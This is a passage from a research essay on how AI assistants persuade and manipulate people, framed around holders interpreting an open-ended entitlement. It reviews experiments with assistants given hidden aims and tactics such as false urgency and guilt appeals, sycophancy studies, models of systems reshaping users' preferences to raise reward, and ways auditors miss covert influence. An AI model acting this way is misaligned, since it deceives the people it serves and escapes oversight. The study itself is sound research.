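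In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the assistant that had a hidden aim, and 41.5% with the one that had both a hidden aim and tactics. The pattern was similar in the financial decisions, where about 60% switched with either manipulative assistant. The financial rate for the neutral assistant is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful.

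A much larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar but less clear-cut result. The 10,101 participants, from the United States, Britain and India, considered a public policy, divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. Some learned about the topic by talking to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of favouring one side. The model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, with half of these people and not to deceive the other half. A comparison group read cards with arguments favouring one side.

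In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Both versions changed policy beliefs more than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly from each other. An auditor who counted manipulative cues would have rated the version with only the hidden goal as much safer, although it may have been about as effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, but this is only a correlation, and the model may have used such appeals when it was already failing to persuade.

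Tactics did matter in some of the other tests. In finance, where the model had its strongest effects overall, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing preferences than the version with only a hidden goal. In health, the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the goal-only version or the cards. The goal-only version was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference between supplements.

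The weak results in health may understate AI's influence on medical questions. The comparison group read cards with one-sided information, so the experiment measured how much more a conversation moved people than biased cards did. The health results may have been weak because the cards worked well, and the health cards, which were presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually effective. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that safety training made the model duller on medical topics, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. A system that helped people interpret a guarantee of medical care might have neither problem.

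Results for people in India also differed significantly from those for people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, people in India were more willing to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they may reflect how readily people in each country change their minds or act on a belief, as well as how they respond to AI. Whatever the cause, a safeguard that worked in one country would need testing again in another.

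### Studies that found little or no effect

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and humans. The average difference was *g* = 0.02, where *g* is a version of Cohen's *d* adjusted for small samples. Results varied widely across the studies, so this average describes few of them well.

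The meta-analysis conflicts with the later experiments less than it seems to. Its search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven used a single written message, so the AI couldn't reply or add further claims. It also compared AI systems with humans, so a result near zero means that the two were about equally persuasive, not that AI systems persuaded nobody. Even so, it shows that AI systems are not automatically exceptional persuaders.

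In one experiment, advice from an AI that had no instructions to persuade had no clear effect on how much people chose to donate. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could all be chance. People still rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the humans'.

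The AI seems to have had so little effect because it went along with people. It endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, though, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

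This supports the view that the argument depends heavily on premise 5, the claim that something in the system favours one answer. Claude more than tripled the canvassers' effect when it had a goal of raising donations, while ChatGPT, which had no such goal, had no detectable effect on a similar decision. The comparison is loose because the models and the sums of money differed, but it suggests that persuasive ability alone doesn't determine anyone's answer. A neutral assistant that agrees with everyone could still make the holder surer of whichever reading she started with.

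An AI system may shift people's opinions even when it isn't instructed to. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with an AI system about the merits of feminism. Two versions of the system took opposing stances, and a third had no assigned stance. People who talked to the third version also became more favourable to feminism. A designer who gives a system no goal still has to check which way its conversations shift people's opinions.

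The effects also fade. In their 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. When they contacted people from the 2026 experiments again, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier donation appeal, whether from an AI system or a canvasser, had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

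### What carries over to an entitlement

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. The holder of an entitlement will live with her reading of it for years, which might make her more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when money depended on their answers, people asked for an AI system's advice less often and were more willing to withhold judgment. But people with a lot to lose can still lack the facts they need. Many workers misunderstood their noncompete clauses even though their jobs and wages were at stake.

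The holder of an entitlement can also take her time, while study participants answered right after a short conversation. Since AI systems owe part of their advantage to speed, a rule giving her a month to think would probably help. But the fading of persuasion over time helps only if her answer isn't yet final. If she gives a binding answer at the end of a persuasive conversation, the system keeps the benefit even if she later changes her mind. If she can revise her answer whenever she likes, the effect has time to fade, but the system can also talk to her again before she revises it.

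Outside experiments, people may not want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues see this as a barrier to mass persuasion. That barrier would hardly protect a holder, who has reason to seek the conversation out because she needs the system's help to learn what treatments exist and to register her reading. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, and she may know very little about a treatment invented last year.

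The biggest difference is that she depends on the system for facts, which makes her position worse. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered short questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for a particular answer. Some had an AI adviser that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

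People therefore learned whom to trust from the answers, not from the quality of the conversation. A holder may eventually get such feedback about facts, such as when a treatment the system dismissed turns out to work for her neighbour. But unlike the misled tenants, she can't get feedback about what her guarantee means. An assistant could mislead her about every unsettled question and still keep her trust by being right about everything she could check.

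Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of 3,208 Americans a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The participants then talked to a model instructed to change their political views. The views of those who saw the warning changed about 48% less, and their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

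This result, which has not yet been peer reviewed, differs from the one for sponsored books, where a warning and labels made little difference. This may be because people expect political arguments to be one-sided and can think of objections once reminded, whereas a shopper has no existing objections to a particular book. A holder considering an unfamiliar treatment may be closer to the shopper. Even in politics, half the effect remained after the warning.

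It is also unclear whether giving a reading is more like holding an opinion or taking an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which shares several authors with the debater experiments, found that AI conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the kinds of conversation that most changed support for the petition weren't the ones that most increased signing, and learning new information was strongly associated only with changes in support. A holder forms an opinion about what her guarantee means and then acts by committing herself to an answer, and a system might influence either step.

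## Changing what the holder wants over time

Most of the persuasion experiments lasted minutes, and their effects faded within months. But an AI system that advises a holder for twenty years can also influence her slowly. Her reading is a function *f*(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the presentation and *b* is everything else. The system directly chooses only *a*, and *b* hardly changes during one conversation. Over the years, though, what the system has told her becomes part of *b*.

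Suppose a holder has to decide whether "the means of a full life" covers a treatment that restores failing memory. Her reading depends on whether she believes the treatment works and on how good a memory she thinks a full life requires at eighty. If the system falsely convinces her that the treatment usually fails, a neighbour who has had it can correct her. But if the system persuades her that sensible people accept forgetting as part of old age, the neighbour's recovery won't change her mind, because she isn't mistaken about the treatment.

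Changing her standard in this way is preference shaping. It is hard to fully separate from changing her beliefs, since people often stop wanting things because they believe they will never get them.

### Wanting less because less is on offer

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines adaptive preferences as "preferences formed in response to circumstances and opportunities". Typically, people scale back their desires to match what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account in 1983, using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this happens unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. His account concerns only how the preference formed, not whether the grapes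 would have been good for the fox.

The fable is a problem for anyone who judges an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's preferences. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, yet by that standard, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm. Similarly, a holder's contentment with the narrow reading doesn't justify that reading if living under it made her content.

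Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried more about deprived people who learn to ask for little, which *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* describes as self-abnegation. Their capability approach considers both what people value and what they have reason to value. A holder who has never heard of the memory treatment hasn't talked herself out of wanting it, so her preference isn't faulty on Elster's account, but Sen and Nussbaum could still object to what her life lacks.

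In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes considered cases in which, unlike in the fable of the fox, somebody gains from a change in what another person wants. He distinguished three dimensions of power. A party can win an open dispute, keep an issue from coming up for decision, or shape what others want so that they accept their place and never complain. An AI system would do the first by overriding the holder's reading and the second by leaving "broad" off the list of options. The third, preference shaping, leaves the least evidence, because people whose wants have been shaped this way don't complain, and neither do people who are really satisfied. To tell the two groups apart, Lukes appealed to people's real interests, roughly what they would want if free of the other party's power, but this requires somebody to say what those interests are.

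### Can anyone call her preference adaptive without insulting her?

Telling a person that her preference is adaptive can insult her by implying that she doesn't know her own mind. Many disabled people, for example, say that their lives go well. Outsiders may dismiss this as coping, although disabled people know those lives best. The holder of an entitlement could also lose the final say on how to read it if a system were allowed to discount adaptive preferences, because the system could reject any reading by labeling it adaptive.

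One reply is that most adapting is harmless. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and that a person's own appraisal of her preferences distinguishes the good ones from the bad. A runner who takes up swimming after an injury, for example, may later approve of the change. This test leaves the judgment to the holder, but a system that has spent years shaping her wants may also have shaped how she appraises them.

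Another reply is to judge her options instead of her state of mind. If she has only ever lived under the narrow reading, she hasn't had much of a choice, however sensible her preference is. In a related approach, *Adaptive preferences in medicine* examines how a patient's outlook and her world shaped each other long before she met the doctor. The natural remedy is to give her better options and ask her again, so no one has to overrule her. This reply is the more useful of the two for entitlements because an auditor can check what the system offered her without judging her values. It doesn't help if the system offered her every option and changed her wants through conversation alone.

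### Twenty small revisions

A system could also narrow an entitlement by small steps, each of which looks reasonable. An invented case shows how.

1. The system proposes that the guarantee shouldn't cover a new treatment when an older one works nearly as well, and the holder agrees.
2. Her answer becomes the precedent, so the next question starts from what the two of them have already settled.
3. She gets used to what she now receives, and so do neighbours who gave the same reading.
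4. The system proposes another small cut, which she compares with last year's cover and not with the original promise.

Suppose each revision removes 3% of whatever the guarantee still covers. After *n* revisions, the share of the original scope that remains is 0.97ⁿ.

| Revisions | Share of the original scope remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 54% |

The steps even get smaller when measured against the original promise. The first removes 3% of it and the twentieth only 1.7%. Suppose the holder would object to any loss of more than 10%. If she compares each proposal with her current cover, she never objects. If she compares it with the original promise, she objects at the fourth revision, which would bring the total loss to 11.5%. Her tolerance is the same either way, so the outcome depends on which comparison she makes, and the system asking her can suggest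 one.

Small revisions do little harm if they don't mostly go in one direction. Ten cuts of 3% and ten extensions of 3% would leave about 99% of the original scope. The scope therefore narrows only if something in the system favours cuts, which is premise 5 of the argument. That bias could be a trained habit, and no one could detect it from a single revision.

Precedents also outlast the persuasion that produced them, since a reading stays in force until somebody reopens the question. This can also work in her favour, because a broad reading can become a precedent. A guarantee may lose half its scope fairly, if each cut removed something people no longer needed. To find out whether the loss was fair, someone has to compare the twentieth reading with the first and ask whether the reasons for the cuts, taken together, justify the whole difference.

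### Eight ways to serve a person who changes

If designers try to prevent this by telling the system to serve the holder's preferences, they must also decide which preferences it should serve if its own conduct changes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for comparing possible answers.

The standard model of an agent's task, a Markov decision process, contains states of the world, the actions available, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of "cognitive states". Each cognitive state *θ* covers everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function *R*_θ. The transition rule

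𝒯(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

gives the probability that action *a*, taken in world state *s* with the person in cognitive state *θ*, leads to the new pair *s*′ and *θ*′. An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. If no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

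In their example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each further one at +100. If the system has three steps and each is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories throughout totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system gains by converting him. A system could gain in the same way by talking a holder into wanting less, since her later gratitude could outweigh her objections now.

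Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean to serve such a person, and find a fault in each.

| Notion | What the system aims for | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The best score when she judges each step as the person she is at that step | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The best score by her judgment at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
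| Initial reward | The best score by her judgment at the start | Can lock in her first views, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | The best score by the judgments she would have come to without the system | Gives up on helping her improve her views further, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The best real-time score among policies that leave her development unaffected | Often leaves the system little to do but nothing |
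| Myopic reward | The best score for the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and still allows quick influence |
| Privileged reward | The best score by one outlook that somebody has chosen as correct | Requires somebody to choose, and can still push her away from that outlook |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every outlook she could reach rates at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

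The failure of initial reward is perhaps the most surprising, because a system that ignores changes in a person's preferences seems to have no reason to cause them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him even after he finds that he hates being a poet.

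Final reward resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate replies after reading them. Carroll and colleagues point out that this may reward a model for winning its raters over by any available means, including flattery and hiding information. Making the system short-sighted isn't a reliable fix either. It rules out influence that takes many steps, but a misleading headline works immediately and loses readers' trust only later.

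ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, uses a test they call unambiguous desirability. A policy *π* passes if

EU_θ(*π*) ≥ EU_θ(*π*_noop) for every *θ* in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by reward function *R*_θ and *π*_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for one outlook without making it worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, since Bob as he is now objects to every conspiracy theory.

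These toy examples are meant to show that each notion can fail, not how often it would. They also assume that designers know how a person's preferences will change. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. The test also assumes a baseline system that does nothing, which is harder to satisfy for entitlements because a duty-bearer that does nothing withholds the treatment. Somebody would have to decide what level of service counts as inaction, and that decision is partly a reading of the guarantee.

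### Should the earlier or the later self decide?

Suppose a holder read an entitlement broadly at forty and reads it narrowly at seventy, after thirty years of the system's advice. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another. If so, examining the preference more closely won't settle whether the holder's earlier or later self should decide.

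The system had less time to influence the earlier self, which is a reason to favor her reading. But she was guessing what it is like to be seventy, and people learn things in thirty years. Giving her the final say would also bind the holder to a reading she has since rejected, perhaps for good reasons. The later self knows more and has to live with the answer. But if the system made her who she is, letting her decide rewards it for changing her. Her sincere approval can't rule out that influence, since Bob the believer also approves.

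The conflict over an entitlement is milder than Bob's in one respect, because people don't have to claim what they are owed. If the guarantee stays broad, each self can take or decline the treatment, so many later selves could accept the earlier reading without losing anything. The exception is a holder who has come to believe that broad claims are unfair to other people. Leaving the guarantee broad overrules her, because she wants the guarantee itself to be narrower.

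### Signs of distorted judgment in real conversations

Carroll and colleagues modeled what could happen, and Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of it in their 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They illustrated the three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the assistant leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. In value judgment distortion, she knows what the forest is but absorbs the assistant's view that economic needs should come first. In action distortion, she asks the assistant to write her public comment, and the comment doesn't express what she thinks.

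Value judgment distortion is the kind closest to preference shaping. Severe cases of every kind were rare, but moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with under 1% of those about software. People interpreting a guarantee of medical care would be in the health category.

The assistant rarely imposed its values on users. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed the answer. So a holder might let the system's standards replace her own even if the system never tries to change them.

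These figures measure only the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no cases of distorted value judgments. The last result is weak evidence that values are safe, because the method depends on the user noticing the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation, and people's standards can shift without their noticing.

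User ratings have a similar weakness. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with potential for distortion, and also to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only in conversations with signs of distorted values or actions, and those signs often included regret. People seem to rate an assistant lower for distortion once they recognise it.

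The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. They studied only Anthropic's assistant, and two of the four authors work for Anthropic. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone's values over time or know what the same person would have thought without the assistant.

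### Studies that follow people over time

Researchers have begun to follow the same people for weeks or months, but they have measured reliance on AI, not changes in values. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. Some had been assigned to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the rest had used AI as usual. The survey found no detectable difference between the groups.

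Problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives, was generally low. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI scored higher a year later. This link was explained mainly by their using it to manage feelings and difficulties, and less by how often they used it. The study was small, and the people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so it may have missed some of those most at risk.

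Interview evidence on whether people come to rely more on AI is mixed. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence on AI with losing first their abilities and then their confidence. A holder who loses confidence in her own judgment may let the system interpret her guarantee for her. But in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), people who felt that AI advice had improved their relationships were more inclined to reduce their use over time, and some said they had learned to handle relationship situations themselves.

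Talking to an AI may also change whom people want to confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

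Most of this gap came from people who were assigned to a human and moved away from AI, so it probably doesn't show a strong pull towards AI. Among them, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one to begin with, so their overall preference barely moved.

A longer study of 981 people found a shift in the other direction. After 28 days of daily conversations with ChatGPT, people's preferences for discussing personal issues had moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. The study had no comparison group without AI. The shift may also reflect a change in how supportive people believe AI to be, more than a change in what they want from a confidant. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected.

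An assistant's manner can also affect what people want. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, or used no AI. People usually preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the affirming AI than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the affirming AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The affirming AI didn't make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did.

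These effects are small, but they concern a safeguard against gradual narrowing of the guarantee. A holder's sister may remember what the guarantee covered ten revisions ago, but she can mention it only if the holder still talks to her about it.

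## Where informing ends and manipulating begins

Steering is any influence, short of force, on how people read their own entitlements. By that definition, a doctor steers her patient when she explains a scan, and nobody objects to that. A rule that protects entitlement holders therefore can't forbid all steering. It has to distinguish informing from manipulating, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

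The five invented cases below illustrate the disagreements. In each, the new treatment fails 40 people in 100, existing care fails 70 in 100, and everything the AI system tells the holder is true.

| Case | What the system does |
|---|---|
| One-sided fact | It benefits from the narrow reading, so it tells her that the new treatment fails 40 people in 100 and leaves out the figure for existing care. |
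| Chosen order | It gives her all the facts but starts with the treatment's failures, because it predicts that this order will lead her to the narrow reading. |
| Requested recommendation | She asks which reading it would choose. It recommends the narrow one, gives its real reasons, and tells her that it keeps more under that reading. |
| Sincere adviser | It gains nothing either way but believes the narrow reading is better for her. Without telling her so, it mentions the true points most likely to bring her round. |
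| Trained habit | It has no plan. Users rewarded reassurance during training, so it tends to reassure her about the care she already has, and reassured people tend to choose the narrow reading. |

### Five accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They find it plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified, for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level so that diners take it without thinking, whereas a nutrition label is open and helps people think. Their account also explains why people feel played when they find out they have been manipulated.

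But people can also manipulate each other openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although his tactic is obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like him have usually tried to hide their tactics and failed. Klenk objects that, on their view, the same behaviour stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. He worries that policymakers would then try to educate victims instead of restraining manipulators.

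Another idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where an unnoticed message makes someone buy a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes the problem with this definition. A strict version misses the father's guilt trip, because his daughter does deliberate. A loose version, which counts any non-rational influence, includes dressing up for a job interview. The strict version also misses the one-sided fact, since the system relies on the holder to reason sensibly from the one figure it gives her. Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons, which fits this case better.

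In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed defining manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. Beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what matters most for her choice. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The one-sided fact fits this definition too, because it keeps the holder's attention away from the comparison she needs.

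Nagging is harder for Noggle to explain. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone until they give in need not cause any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover people who act against their better judgment, so giving in counts as the parents' mistake. It is still unclear whether pressure always works by getting people to act against their better judgment.

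Supporters of this approach also disagree about whose standards determine whether a state of mind is faulty. Noggle's early account uses the influencer's, so Werner (2024) calls it influencer-centred in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Entitlements raise a further problem because no reading of "the means of a full life" is simply false. The holder's state of mind can't be faulty just because she reads the phrase a particular way, so any fault has to lie in the beliefs, emotions or attention that led her to that reading.

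In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats an attempt to influence someone's choice as more manipulative the further it falls short of "sufficiently" engaging her ability to reflect and deliberate. An advertisement that links a slide projector to memories of childhood is a mild case. He thinks plain facts are usually hard to call manipulative, but he makes an exception for a disclosure that fixes people's attention on one of many aspects of a situation, as the one-sided fact does.

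Sunstein acknowledges a possible counterexample to his definition. Some judgments, such as finding a person attractive, are automatic and don't call for reflection, but someone might still manipulate them with vivid associations. The counterexample matters little here, because interpreting a guarantee does call for reflection. The word "sufficiently" in the definition is a bigger problem, since somebody has to decide how much reflection is enough.

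On Klenk's account, someone acts manipulatively if they try to make a person do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. He first called such influence careless, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care. He also no longer requires an intention. Influence is manipulative if it has a function, such as keeping users watching, and its method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons. A video site's recommendation algorithm can therefore manipulate people.

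Under this account, Moti Gorin's imagined politician, who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, is also manipulative. So are many others, including parents who get small children to do things by whatever works. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He concedes that his account still needs a fuller explanation of what it takes to reveal reasons, and that it risks classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

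The next table applies the accounts to the five cases, using the strict version of "bypassing reason".

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty state of mind | Too little reflection | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided fact | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen order | Yes | Partly | If she gives the early facts too much weight | Slightly | Yes |
| Requested recommendation | No | No | No | No | No |
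| Sincere adviser | Yes | No | Depends on whose standards count | Probably | Yes |
| Trained habit | No, because nobody intends it | No | No, because nobody attempts it | Possibly | Yes |

The requested recommendation passes every test, but only because the system gives its real reasons and discloses its stake. If the system had instead given whichever reasons it expected to persuade, Klenk would count the recommendation as manipulation. If it had also hidden its stake, Susser and colleagues probably would too.

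Only Klenk's account clearly covers the trained habit. The system reassures the holder because reassurance wins approval, so it manipulates her into contentment, and the narrow reading is a by-product. His account is also the most useful for the sincere adviser, which has a good motive. Such a motive can sometimes justify manipulation, but according to the encyclopedia, few if any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

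### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

These accounts mostly describe human manipulators. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four features that a definition for AI systems might use. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent, whether or not it has a mind, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. One proposal they discuss is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

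The last two cases are difficult because incentive and intent can occur separately, so a rule that required both could miss both cases. The sincere adviser picks its points to change the holder's mind, which shows intent, but it may have no incentive. The trained habit involves no intent, but it does have an incentive, because reassurance earned the system rewards.

An incentive alone doesn't show manipulation, because a system may never act on it. Intent is hard to establish in a language model, because nobody can directly observe the model's objective or how it represents the world. One approach is to change what an action causes and see whether the system's behaviour changes too. If the system stopped putting the treatment's failures first once that order no longer favoured the narrow reading, this would suggest that it had chosen the order for its effect. Leaving intent out of the definition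 would avoid this difficulty, but a system trying actions at random could then count as manipulating someone by accident.

Covertness is no easier to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even its designers may not understand what it does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully accepts it has been persuaded, while one who knows about it and doesn't accept it has been coerced. But the daughter in Barnhill's example doesn't seem to have been coerced. She knows what her father is doing and resents it, but she could still have gone to New York.

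People disagree about which changes in a person are harmful. Some researchers try to avoid this dispute by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reply that a system that teaches mathematics would be useless if it couldn't influence its students' beliefs, and that people can meaningfully consent to such influence. The holder gives similar consent when she asks for a recommendation.

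### When every answer has a foreseeable result

The hardest case for any of these definitions is a system that can predict what the holder will do after each answer it might give. Suppose she asks whether the new treatment is any good, and the system correctly predicts the following:

| The system's reply | Her reading |
|---|---|
| "The new treatment fails 40 people in 100." | Narrow |
| "Existing care fails 70 people in 100." | Broad |
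| Both figures, the new treatment first | Narrow |
| Both figures, existing care first | Broad |
| No reply | Narrow |

In the notation used earlier, her reading is *f*(*a*, *b*). A system that knows *f* and *b* can choose her reading by choosing the presentation *a*, and silence is one possible value of *a*. Posner, in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, a comment on Sunstein's paper, counts silence as manipulation when someone notices another person's incorrect assumption and takes advantage of it by not correcting it.

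Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the system still has to decide which replies to choose between. If it gave all five replies the same chance, she would have a 60% chance of getting the narrow reading. So if knowingly settling her answer counted as manipulation, this system could not avoid manipulating her.

One way out is to judge the system by how it selects its reply, not by what the reply leads to. The encyclopedia defends a similar idea with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway car on his way to a job interview. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a system that can't avoid influencing the holder can still avoid choosing its words for their effect on her reading. It could give both figures, with existing care first, to everyone who asks. It would predict that this holder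 will say "broad" and another "narrow", but it wouldn't have chosen its words to produce either answer.

This rule forbids the one-sided fact, the chosen order and the sincere adviser's selection of points. It can't forbid all prediction, because explaining something well requires predicting what the listener will understand. But a system could choose words she will understand without considering how she will then read her entitlement. If the clearest wording also favours one reading, the system may use it, provided it would still have done so if that wording had favoured the other reading.

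The rule itself also has foreseeable effects. Putting existing care first and putting the new treatment first both sound fair, but suppose the first order would lead 40 holders in 100 to the narrow reading and the second would lead 60. Whoever chooses the rule then determines the share of narrow readings, so choosing the rule raises the original problem again. The problem is less serious if the person choosing has no stake and hasn't seen the predictions. Even then, the readings of at least 20 holders in 100 would depend on which order was chosen, so they would not be fully the holders' own, even though nobody had manipulated them.

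Training can create the same problem without anyone choosing a rule. The reassuring system acquired its habit in training because of how people reacted to it. Its choice of words still seems innocent because the system never uses a prediction about the holder, so anyone judging that choice has to examine the training as well.

A simpler test is to ask what the system would have told the holder if it had stood to keep more under the broad reading. The one-sided fact fails this test because the system would have given her the figure for existing care instead, and the chosen order fails too. Researchers can approximate the test by changing a system's instructions, as Jiang and colleagues did when they compared assistants' recommendations with and without a sales goal.

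But the test detects only the influence of a stake. The sincere adviser passes because it has no stake to reverse, and the system with the trained habit passes because it reassures people whatever it stands to gain. Reversing the system's opinion as well would catch the sincere adviser, but it would also wrongly fail a recommendation the person asked for, because an honest adviser with the opposite opinion should recommend the opposite.

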